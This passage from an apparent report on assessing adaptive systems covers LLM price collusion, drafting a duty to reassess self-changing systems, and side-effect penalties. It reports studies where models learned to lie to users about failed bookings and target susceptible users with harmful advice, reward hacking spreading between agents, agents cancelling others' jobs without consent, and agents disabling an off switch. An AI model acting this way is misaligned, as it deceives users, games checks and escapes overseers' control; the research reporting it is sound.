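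### Whether the pricing results carry over to real markets

One objection to the simulations is that the programs learned too slowly to matter. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if sellers changed prices hourly. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose slow learners and treat the time scale as an open question, but they note that prices began to rise well before the programs settled.

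Language models weaken this objection because they are already trained when they begin setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers, and the models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Harmless-looking phrases in their instructions substantially affected how high prices went, and a concern about price wars was one of the causes. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them. A company that reworded its pricing agent's instructions might therefore unintentionally change what customers pay, although these results also come from simulations.

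Collusion also depends on the number of sellers and the design of the software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most of this research concerns markets with two sellers, whereas economic theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion is harder to sustain with more. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, collusion weakened as sellers joined but was still substantial with three or four. Whether prices end up competitive may also depend on whether a program learns only from the profits it earned or also from those it would have earned at other prices.

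The German study avoids the problems of simulation, but it cannot show what the software was doing. Its researchers inferred from pricing habits which stations had adopted software, and could not see which program a station used. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from a single supplier, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same program, margins may have risen because of how one company designed it rather than because separate programs learned to cooperate. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that the two explanations have different implications for regulators. Drivers pay more in either case, but under the first explanation the supplier is far better placed than any station to assess the effect.

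The simulations show that independent learning algorithms can arrive at high prices without being told to, and the German data make it likely that pricing software raised margins in one industry. Nobody has yet shown that separate programs learned to collude on their own in a real market.

### Models that learn from their users' approval

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, and the updated model flattered people in general. In earlier simulations, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), similar training produced a model that behaved badly towards a few users and well towards everyone else. The researchers started with a small open model that had already received safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. In each round,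 they trained the model on those ratings and then collected new conversations with the updated version.

At first, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful replies, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking assistant's tool returned an error that users could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users said they were tempted, although the victims of a theft could not rate the conversation that led to it.

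Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward bad advice. The background notes implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes did not mark susceptible users as gullible.

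Standard tests would have missed this. Training on ratings often left the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language unchanged, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Reading a sample of conversations would not have been much more reliable. Even if every conversation with a susceptible user was harmful, a reviewer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no harmful one (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

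Some of the remedies made the harm harder to find. When safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data, the model improved on the benchmarks but kept giving harmful advice in the therapy setting. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. With this filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

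The experiments involved no real users, and the models were small by current standards. Williams and colleagues claim only that a small minority of real people might rate replies as the simulated users did, not that such ratings are typical. The result for the 2 per cent depends only on that modest assumption. To detect the problem, an assessment would have had to compare the advice given to different groups of users, using conversations like those in the training data. It would also have had to measure how users fared without relying on their ratings, for example by checking whether the traveller had a ticket.

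### Agents that share records and resources

AI agents can influence one another without any training, through the files and messages they share. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, which meant a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated.

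Agents working in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, but comparing them with the 94 per cent somewhat exaggerates the teammate's influence, because the team instructions also said that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Adding only that sentence led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. A cleaner comparison varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent in the main model and from 17 to 58 per cent in another.

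Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. The cheat may have partly shown them what to do, since it was the only code they could see that passed the test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, and the others in 2 per cent. The overall cheating rate rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later, but only to 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. It is less clear whether the habit lasts. When all the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.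 In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

The weights of these models never changed, so a safety test of each agent alone would have given the same reassuring result before and after the cheating spread. An assessment would have had to put agents together, let them see one another's graded work, and track a planted cheat from agent to agent. It would also have had to examine the automatic check, whose mistaken approvals caused much of the harm. The figures come from a narrow set-up in which every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, most of the agents ran on one model, and Vaid usually supplied the first cheat. They do not show how often such an outbreak would start by itself in ordinary use.

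People can lose out even when no agent breaks a rule. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In its 77 scenarios, users had to share something scarce. In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, and success meant seeing the urgent patient in time and rebooking whoever lost their slot. The table gives results for two models, with agents that could message each other. The clinic figures are success rates, and the others are percentages of the best achievable value.

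| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the remaining scenarios, which involved group meals and travel bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. Paliskara and colleagues had chosen requests that each model could handle alone, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem. It arose with the shared computing budget because many agents in large teams never acted, and in the group bookings because an agent often paid before reading another user's message.

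Separate agents do not necessarily do worse than one agent working alone. Clearer instructions to every agent in the clinic raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above that of the single agent. The researchers designed the scenarios so that requests would conflict. Because the agents did not learn from one run to the next, the results concern emergent behaviour more than adaptation. They still matter to anyone assessing an adaptive system, because a change that looks safe in one agent may not be safe once that agent shares a calendar or a budget with others.

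Measuring only the group's total result could also miss harm to individual users. In the tests with a computing budget, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to an AI judge whose verdicts the researchers did not check against human ones. Agents running on Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so an assessment based only on the total would have counted the cancellations as an improvement. An assessment would also need to record whose jobs the agents cancelled.

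## What should the obligation say, and whom should it bind?

A duty to assess adaptations can fail because of its wording. It leaves out bystanders, such as the hospital patient on crutches, if it protects only users, and nobody is bound when the robot retunes itself if the duty applies only to the person who makes a change. Engineers have written several texts that a drafter could start from, but the texts differ on who owes the duty and what triggers it.

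### Texts a drafter could start from

Principle 2.5 of the Association for Computing Machinery's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (ACM, 2018) has the closest existing wording. Under this principle, a system whose future risks cannot be reliably predicted "requires frequent reassessment of risk as the system ..." and should not be deployed without it. Computing professionals must also report to "appropriate parties" anything that might result in major risk.

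The principle applies when a system is unpredictable, whether or not the system changes. It sensibly covers a locked model in unfamiliar surroundings. But the maker of the hospital robot could argue that a speed setting with a known range is predictable, so the principle requires no reassessment when the robot speeds up.

An earlier draft, which Communications of the ACM published for comment, called for extraordinary care with "self-changing systems" and for reassessment "as the system develops". The final text instead has "machine learning systems" and "evolves in use". The second change makes it clear that the duty continues after release, but the first narrows the call for extraordinary care. It leaves out systems such as the X-15's MH-96 controller, which changed itself without any machine learning.

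The ACM code addresses computing professionals as individuals, and ACM can enforce it only against its own members. It also mostly uses "should" rather than "must". By the drafters' count, the third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. *ACM Code of Ethics*, their article in Communications of the ACM, explains that two principles may conflict, and a professional who "must" follow both would then break the code whatever they did.

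Other parts of the code fill some of the gaps. People responsible for unintended harm have to undo or mitigate it as far as possible, and professionals should carefully analyse the emergent properties of systems. But the only principle that mentions software updates, the one on modifying systems, covers effects on users but not on bystanders.

Some ACM members asked for explicit guidance on artificial intelligence. The drafters replied that the general principles already implied it, since principle 2.5 would require people working on AI to analyse the possible effects of "self-mutating code". Weyns (2020), in *Towards a code of ethics for autonomous and self-adaptive systems*, argued instead that self-adaptive systems need new principles because they act autonomously. His three-page paper starts from a code that ACM and the engineering society IEEE wrote for software engineers, and suggests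 an initial set of new principles to inspire an extended code.

Weyns is right that general principles leave out too much. An engineer can infer from principle 2.5 that somebody should analyse self-changing code, but not who must repeat the analysis three years after release, or which changes require it. Autonomy would be a poor trigger for the obligation, though, because it would exclude simple devices such as the adaptive thermostat.

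Gabriel and Goldman, in *Conscientious Software*, give the responsibility to the code. They object to treating software as a factory product that developers test, ship and then leave to its users. Their software would keep testing itself and its environment after installation and send the results to its developers after each update. Users could completely undo any installation. A separate part of the system would handle this upkeep, much as a managing system does. In one example, a word processor detects that another program is recording music and uses less processor time so the recording isn't disrupted.

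The word processor in that example protects a program it does not depend on. Most of the tests Gabriel and Goldman describe instead check how the environment affects the software. A duty to the surroundings requires measuring how the software affects its environment. Gabriel and Goldman also use "responsibility" to mean only that the software performs certain tasks. Software can run a test or restore an old version, but it cannot compensate an injured patient or answer to a regulator. A drafter can therefore adopt their list of tasks but has to place the duty on people and organisations.

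### Writing the clauses

In the hospital illustration, it makes sense to divide the safety work between the robot's maker and the hospital according to what each knows. The maker knows how the robot can change but not who uses the corridor, while the hospital knows the corridor but cannot inspect the software. If only one of them had the duty, some risks would go uncovered, and if both had the whole duty, each might leave the work to the other.

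Nobody can assess every small adjustment, so a drafter might limit the duty to material changes. The text should then measure each change from the last assessed version, because a self-tuning system could otherwise change substantially through small steps that each count as immaterial. Suppose that any speed increase below 5 per cent is immaterial. Thirteen increases of 2 per cent would make the robot 29 per cent faster and lengthen its braking distance by 67 per cent, but none would count as material if each were compared only with the version before it.

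The standard is harder to settle. A rule against all harm is unworkable because a robot that makes a nurse step aside does a little harm. People who commented on the ACM code made the same point about most systems. Requiring the system to be no worse than before allows any danger it had at release to remain. It could also prevent the hospital from moving the robot out of the physiotherapy corridor, because people in the new corridor would be slightly worse off. Requiring only that risk be as low as reasonable allows such trade-offs, but it lets the organisation that benefits decide what is reasonable. A compromise is to let the risk to a group rise only when a named person has accepted the increase and recorded why.

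Under ACM's "frequent reassessment", a harmful change could run until the next review. Assessing a change before it takes effect avoids this, but assessors cannot fully predict how people will react, for example whether patients will start to avoid the corridor. The duty therefore has to require assessment both before and after a change, with an exception for urgent repairs. Restoring the old version is usually the right response to a failed assessment, but not if that version has a dangerous fault. Gabriel and Goldman likewise warn that fixing an error can do more harm than leaving it alone.

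No law or code contains the following model text, which combines these choices:

1. The maker of an adaptive system must assess each kind of change the system can undergo, including changes that come from the maker's suppliers. The operator must assess what those changes may do where it uses the system. Both may use software to gather evidence, but they remain responsible for the result.
2. A kind of change needs an assessment if it could alter the system's effects on its surroundings. Small changes count together, measured from the last assessed version.
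3. The assessment must cover all the people, organisations and other systems that the change could affect, whether or not they use the system. It must consider separately any group that the change could affect differently.
4. The maker and the operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonable. They may accept a material increase in the risk to any group only if a named person has recorded the reasons and has found no reasonable way to avoid it.
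5. The assessment must come before the change takes effect. A change that removes an urgent danger may go first if the assessment follows within a period set in advance. Afterwards, the maker and the operator must look for effects they did not foresee.
6. If a change fails its assessment, or takes effect without one where clause 5 does not allow this, they must restore the last assessed version or, if that would be unsafe, stop the system. They must promptly report serious risks to the people who can act on them.

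If the maker and the hospital have assessed the robot at speeds up to 1.1 metres per second, it may retune itself within that range any number of times without new paperwork. Before it goes faster, the hospital has to consider the patients on crutches as a separate group. After any increase, somebody has to ask the physiotherapists whether patients still practise in the corridor.

### An update from a remote supplier

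A change that comes from outside the hospital is a harder test. Suppose a separate company supplies the robot's obstacle detector and sends a new version to every robot overnight. The new version is better at recognising people who walk normally but worse at recognising people on crutches. The table shows how six plausible wordings of the obligation would apply to this update.

| Wording | Result |
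|---|---|
| Operators must assess the changes they make | The hospital changed nothing, so it owes nothing |
| Developers must assess the changes they make | The supplier tests the detector without knowing the corridor, and the robot's maker owes nothing |
| Any change to the system's goals or settings needs an assessment | Both stayed the same, so nobody has to assess the update |
| Users must be no worse off | The wards still get their deliveries, so the update passes |
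| The system must be no more dangerous on average | The update passes, although it endangers people on crutches |
| The operator must reassess the system every year | The new detector may run for months before anyone checks it |

The wording about averages fails because the average can improve while one group is put at greater risk. Suppose the robot meets 100,000 people in a year, 4,000 of them on crutches, and the old detector recognised one person in 1,000 too late, whether or not they were on crutches. There would be 100 late detections, four of them involving people on crutches. The new version is late for one in 2,000 people who walk normally and one in 200 on crutches, or 48 and 20 people respectively. Late detections fall from 100 to 68 overall but rise from four to 20 for people on crutches.

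Under the model text, the maker must assess the update because it came from a supplier, and the hospital must consider its effect on the people in the corridor. People on crutches count as a separate group, so the assessment cannot rely on the improved average alone. The robots keep the old detector until the assessment is complete.

The model text has weaknesses too. It binds the supplier only indirectly, so the maker needs a contract that requires the supplier to give advance notice of updates and allows the maker to hold them back. If fifty makers use the same detector, they may all repeat the same tests unless the supplier shares its evidence. The exception for urgent changes could also tempt a supplier to call every update urgent, and a later assessment would reveal this only after the robots had been using the update.

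### Fixed rules or ethical reasoning at runtime

The model text leaves open how an adaptive system should choose among safe and lawful options when people want different things. In the hospital, a patient walking in the corridor may want the robot to chime as it approaches, while another patient nearby is trying to sleep. Engineers disagree about whether to settle such conflicts by rules or let the system resolve them while it runs.

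In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) use rules agreed by ethicists, lawyers and other experts. The rules specify what the system must do in given circumstances, along with any exceptions, and they express shared social norms, not individual preferences. Engineers check the rules for conflicts and load them into a separate subsystem, which monitors the system and makes it comply.

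One of their rules is for a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm. If somebody is nearby, it must fly home instead, because the alarm is loud. If the temperature is also above 35 degrees Celsius, which the rule treats as a sign of fire, neither obligation applies. An auditor can work out what this rule requires in any situation. But it would also cancel the drone's duty to fly home on an ordinary hot afternoon, when there is no fire. The process allows experts to revise the rule, provided that somebody notices the problem.

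Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that designers cannot settle everything by rules in advance. They adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics is the set of binding limits imposed by law, regulation and safety requirements. Soft ethics covers the choices left within those limits, where more than one answer may be defensible. For example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but how much it may disturb wildlife or intrude on residents' privacy can vary with the season, the place and the people concerned.

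Autili and colleagues think more careful specification would not remove the difficulty, because designers cannot observe everyone's expectations beforehand, those expectations depend on circumstances, and people can interpret the same stated value differently. Dusparic and Cardozo add that a system may have to make an ethical choice in an unknown situation without human guidance. Autili and colleagues therefore want designers to write "ethical meta-requirements", which specify how a system acquires, represents, updates and enforces preferences while it runs. The system would negotiate among the people it affects, including those who never use it, without reducing values such as privacy and fairness to a single score. It would also record an explanation of each trade-off.

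Autili and colleagues propose a research agenda and do not yet have a working system or experiment to support it. They leave open how to represent people who cannot take part, such as a visitor who crosses the hospital corridor once, and how a system could learn from feedback without becoming vulnerable to manipulation. OpenAI's sycophantic update shows that learning from feedback can go wrong even when nobody is trying to manipulate the system.

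The two approaches overlap, and Filippone worked on both papers. Both keep binding constraints, and *A Reference Architecture for Ethical Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) also separates regulatory constraints from personal preferences. They differ over who should settle the remaining choices. For a duty to the surroundings, the binding limits should cover the risk of injuring a patient on crutches, so that a ward's request for faster deliveries can't override it, while the chime can vary with people's preferences. People should decide which matters are negotiable, because limits that the system could make negotiable itself would not be binding.

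A system that learns preferences also changes its behaviour, so the learning is itself an adaptation. The model text needs one more clause to cover it:

7. If a system learns people's preferences while it runs, the maker must state whose preferences count, how the system learns them, how it resolves conflicts, and which limits no preference can override. The maker must ensure that the system records each resulting change and the reasons for it.

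### Objections to the duty

Terms such as "material" and "reasonable" may be too vague to guide anyone. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes of conduct in general are so vague that developers pick the principles that suit them, turn to ethics only after the event, or rely on gut feeling. The paper recommends that development teams deliberate about ethics as part of their work.

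ACM's drafters refused many requests to define terms such as "harm". They argued that social values change and that professionals should practise ethical reflection instead of applying the code like an algorithm. This is a fair reply for a code that guides willing professionals, but a hospital may have to prove that it has met its duty. That is easier if the hospital and the maker agree on figures before the change. They might count a 10 per cent increase in braking distance as material, which corresponds to a speed increase of just under 5 per cent. Neither could then choose a more convenient figure after an accident. Defining harm in general terms that a program can check is harder, and Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tackled that problem in 1994.

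Cost is a more serious objection for small developers, because an assessment takes much the same work whether a company sells ten robots or ten thousand. Some might respond by locking their products, which carries its own risks. But an exemption based on company size would be wrong, since a small maker's robot can injure a patient as badly as a large maker's. The effort required should depend on how much harm a change could do. Assessing kinds of change, rather than each adjustment, also spreads the cost. Under an ACM principle, people who lack the expertise for a task must tell their client or employer, who can then give them time to learn, hire somebody else or abandon the project. This may keep some small developers out of hospitals, which would be the right outcome for some products.

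A system that adapts hundreds of times a week will have to check many of its own changes, since people could not review them all. But its check may repeat the mistake it made in the change. Gabriel and Goldman want separate code to detect and repair faults, but warn that the separation does not help if both parts have to implement the same difficult algorithm and contain the same errors. If the hospital robot judges its new speed by counting near misses with its own obstacle detector, it will not count the people the detector fails to see.

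Suppose that a planning program and a checking program each miss one dangerous change in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss only one in a hundred, but if they share the same fault, one in ten still gets through. The check should therefore use different sensors or data as well as separate software. For the robot, these could be a corridor camera or incident reports from staff. The robot's maker also has an interest in a favourable result, even if it uses a second program to do the checking. For changes that could cause serious injury, somebody outside the company should examine the checking method, even if software then applies it.

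Requiring people to take responsibility might also make a system less safe, because they can be slow, distracted or wrong. Rogério de Lemos discussed where this argument leads in the ethics session of a 2020 conference on self-adaptive systems (ACM SIGSOFT, *SEAMS '20*, 2020). In *Human in the Loop* (2020), he observes that engineers have always designed feedback control to remove people from the loop. He describes a "point of no return" at which people perceive any human involvement as doing more harm than good, and asks what assurances society would then need. He also warns that accidents will follow if people do not know about a system's changes and their implications.

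De Lemos raises these questions but offers no evidence on when human involvement becomes harmful. The model text does not depend on the answer, because it requires people to set the limits in advance and decide whether to accept any material increase in risk, but not to approve each adjustment. A nurse who had to confirm every change of speed would soon do so without looking. The nurse still needs to know that the robot has become faster and whom to call to have it stopped.

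## How can harm to the surroundings be defined precisely enough to test?

The hospital and the maker of its delivery robot can agree that a 10 per cent longer braking distance is material because a program can measure it. Before a program can measure harm, somebody has to define it using what the robot's sensors detect or its records contain. Engineers call such a definition a safety property, meaning a precise statement of something that must never happen, which a program can check against a model of the system or a record of its behaviour. Researchers have tried to turn "do no harm" into a checkable statement by listing forbidden outcomes, measuring how much a system changes the world, and writing rules for particular situations.

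### Forbidding named harms

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a program could obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. They worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. In one of their examples, a user asks a software assistant to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

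Their planner accepts two kinds of constraint: dont-disturb constraints, which name conditions the agent must never make false, and restore constraints, which name conditions it may make false while it works but must make true again before it finishes. Under a restore constraint, for example, an agent that uncompresses old files to search them has to compress them again.

The formal definitions need some notation. W₀ describes the world when the agent receives its command, Wⱼ describes it after the agent's jth action, and Wₙ describes it after the last one. G is the user's goal. C is a condition with a variable in it, such as "file f exists", and Cθ is the same condition about a particular thing, such as "the file paper.tex exists". The symbol ⊨ means that the description or goal on its left makes the condition on its right true, and ¬ means "not". A plan satisfies the constraints if the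 following holds for every Cθ:

dont-disturb(C): if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ after every action j

restore(C): if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Both definitions begin with "if W₀ ⊨ Cθ", so they forbid only new violations. An agent that has to keep a user's files private may leave a file public if it already was. The condition also prevents the constraints from contradicting one another, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. Ordinary constraints require a condition to be true whatever the starting point, and no general procedure can always determine whether a set of them is consistent.

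Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes priority over restore constraints. The agent must refuse to free disk space if the only way to do so is to delete valuable documents. It leaves a file uncompressed if the goal requires that.

In the disk-space example, the constraint is that every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist:

dont-disturb(on-tape(f) or exists(f))

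Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex. Before adding the action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the two would clash. Deleting paper.tex breaks the constraint if the file has no copy on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

- Disavow: the planner may ignore the threat if the effect was already true at the start. This would apply if somebody had deleted paper.tex earlier, but the file still exists.
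- Confront: if the action does damage only under some condition, the planner can make that condition false. A clean-up command that skipped locked files would allow this, because the planner could lock paper.tex first. The ordinary delete command has no such condition.
- Evade: the planner can make sure that the constraint still holds after the action. Here it can copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
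- Refuse: the planner can leave the action out and look for another way to free space.

The agent therefore has to archive the file or leave it alone. Each comparison is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Restore constraints give a weaker guarantee because the planner first finds a safe plan, then adds clean-up steps and abandons any it cannot achieve. It may therefore leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, partly because most actions on files and in kitchens are easy to reverse.

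For the hospital robot, one might write dont-disturb(clear(d)) for every fire door d and restore(closed(d)) for every ward door d. If a porter has left a bed in front of one fire door, the robot doesn't have to move it, but it must not park in front of another fire door. It may open a ward door to make a delivery but must close it afterwards. Neither constraint covers a change in top speed, which would need another condition, such as that the robot can always stop before it reaches the nearest person.

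The starting point for measuring changes is a problem when a system runs for years. Weld and Etzioni measure from the moment the user gives a command, so a door the robot fails to close on Monday counts as already open when it receives a new command on Tuesday. The hospital would need to measure changes from one fixed reference, as the model text does with the last assessed version.

The method also assumes that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has entirely predictable effects. None of these assumptions is true in a hospital corridor, where the detector misses people, patients step out of doorways, and braking depends on the floor. Weld and Etzioni say the most important question they leave open is how to relax the first two. They also consider agents that would prevent other people from causing harm,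 but expect users to find this extremely annoying. Such an agent might also neglect useful work to look for dangers.

### Checking the outcome instead of the plan

Recent tests of AI agents avoid most of these assumptions by inspecting what an agent did rather than predicting what it will do. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 150 programming tasks with two automatic tests, one for whether the agent did the job and one for a particular harm. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file's contents to another, but doesn't append them again if it runs twice. An agent can prevent the repetition by emptying the source file after copying it, which the user never requested.

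Leading agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by searching for wordings that led weaker agents to finish the task and cause harm, so these figures do not estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use. The result does show that completing a task is poor evidence that an agent caused no harm, and that harm can be tested as mechanically as success.

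A test for one named harm will miss all the others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reverses the list by specifying what an agent may change and counting everything else as collateral damage:

collateral damage = changes the agent made, minus those the user authorised and any routine bookkeeping

An agent causes collateral damage if, for instance, it is asked to cancel one meeting and also cancels the rest of the series. Across 11 models and 201 office tasks, agents caused such damage in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question before changing anything, and 8.4 per cent otherwise.

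Checking the hospital robot against a list of permitted corridors, doors and speeds would reveal when it took a new route, even if nobody had foreseen a problem there. But *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures breaches of permission, not the severity of harm. The robot might take an unauthorised route without harming anyone, or frighten a patient on crutches while moving at an authorised speed. The robot's user grants the permission without the patient's involvement.

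### Measuring side effects without a list

Some researchers have tried to avoid lists altogether. Their work concerns reinforcement learning, and the designer subtracts a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The baseline state is the world as it would be if the agent had caused no side effects, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The difficulty is choosing the baseline and how to measure distance from it.

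Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure distance by the situations that the agent could have brought about from the baseline but no longer can. With s for the current state, s′ for the baseline and N for the number of possible states, relative reachability is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × sum over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

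R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a linen trolley stands in the hospital robot's way. The trolley can be in any of three places in the open corridor or in a corner, from which the robot cannot pull it out. This example counts only the trolley's position. If the robot pushes the trolley to another open place, it can still move it to all four places, so the distance is 0. If it pushes the trolley into the corner, it loses the three open places, so the distance is 3/4 = 0.75. If the route that jams the trolley earns a reward of 1 and a slower route earns 0.9, the slower route scores higher when 1 − 0.75β is less than 0.9, which means when β is above about 0.13.

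A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It would give the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a similar test with a box, agents trained with this measure pushed the box into the corner.

Attainable utility preservation uses goals in place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

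penalty = sum over extra goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale = sum over extra goals i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, R is the task reward, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The table applies this to the trolley with three invented goals, treating each route as one action.

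| Extra goal | Robot waits | Trolley into corner | Trolley to open place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the trolley to the linen store | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Reach the charging dock | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reach the pharmacy | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total change from waiting | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Change ÷ scale (20) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With λ = 0.5, the quick route is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and the slower one 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85, so the robot leaves the trolley in the open.

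The penalty counts the easier access to the pharmacy as an impact, although it is an improvement, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent can achieve almost nothing once somebody switches it off, so disabling the switch would increase its ability to achieve every goal. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, versions that penalised only losses did disable the switch.

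### How side-effect measures fail

The choice of baseline matters a lot. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer could not undo eating it.

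Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A hospital robot with this baseline might deliver a medicine and then have a reason to take it away.

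Both groups therefore prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent must also forecast what would follow, since a vase that it puts on the belt will break only later. This approach solves the two problems above but works only if doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driverless car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so it would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A hospital robot that does nothing in a doorway may block an emergency bed.

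The stepwise baseline also does not encourage an agent to clean up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. A restore constraint would require it to.

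Lindner and colleagues also argue that these measures need some notion of value, because the size of a change does not indicate whether it is good or bad. A patient swallowing a delivered medicine is an irreversible change, but it is also the purpose of the delivery. A designer can lower the penalty until useful work becomes worthwhile, but this also reduces the penalty for harmful changes. If the penalty is too high, the agent does nothing. In the 2019 experiments, reaching the goal ended the task, so the agent could no longer achieve any extra goal. The penalty therefore equalled its scale, λ, and the adjusted reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, no agent reached the goal.

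Those experiments used small grids with a few dozen states. Attainable utility preservation was the only variant to pass all five tests, but *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that such measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. That paper introduced a game with billions of possible states, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents on four tasks in the game and measured how much the agents disturbed green patterns that did not affect their reward.

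With the penalty, side effects fell on all four tasks, to between 28 and about 75 per cent of their level without it. The agents earned more reward on two tasks, about the same on one, and less on the other. When the penalty was large, they stopped moving. A simpler penalty, which counted every changed cell, prevented more side effects on some tasks where little else changed, but the agent usually earned nothing on the task with the most random change. These results are encouraging for a method that used no information about what to protect. However, the main comparison tested agents in the environments where they had trained, and the method had not been tried on agents that see only part of their world, as a hospital robot does.

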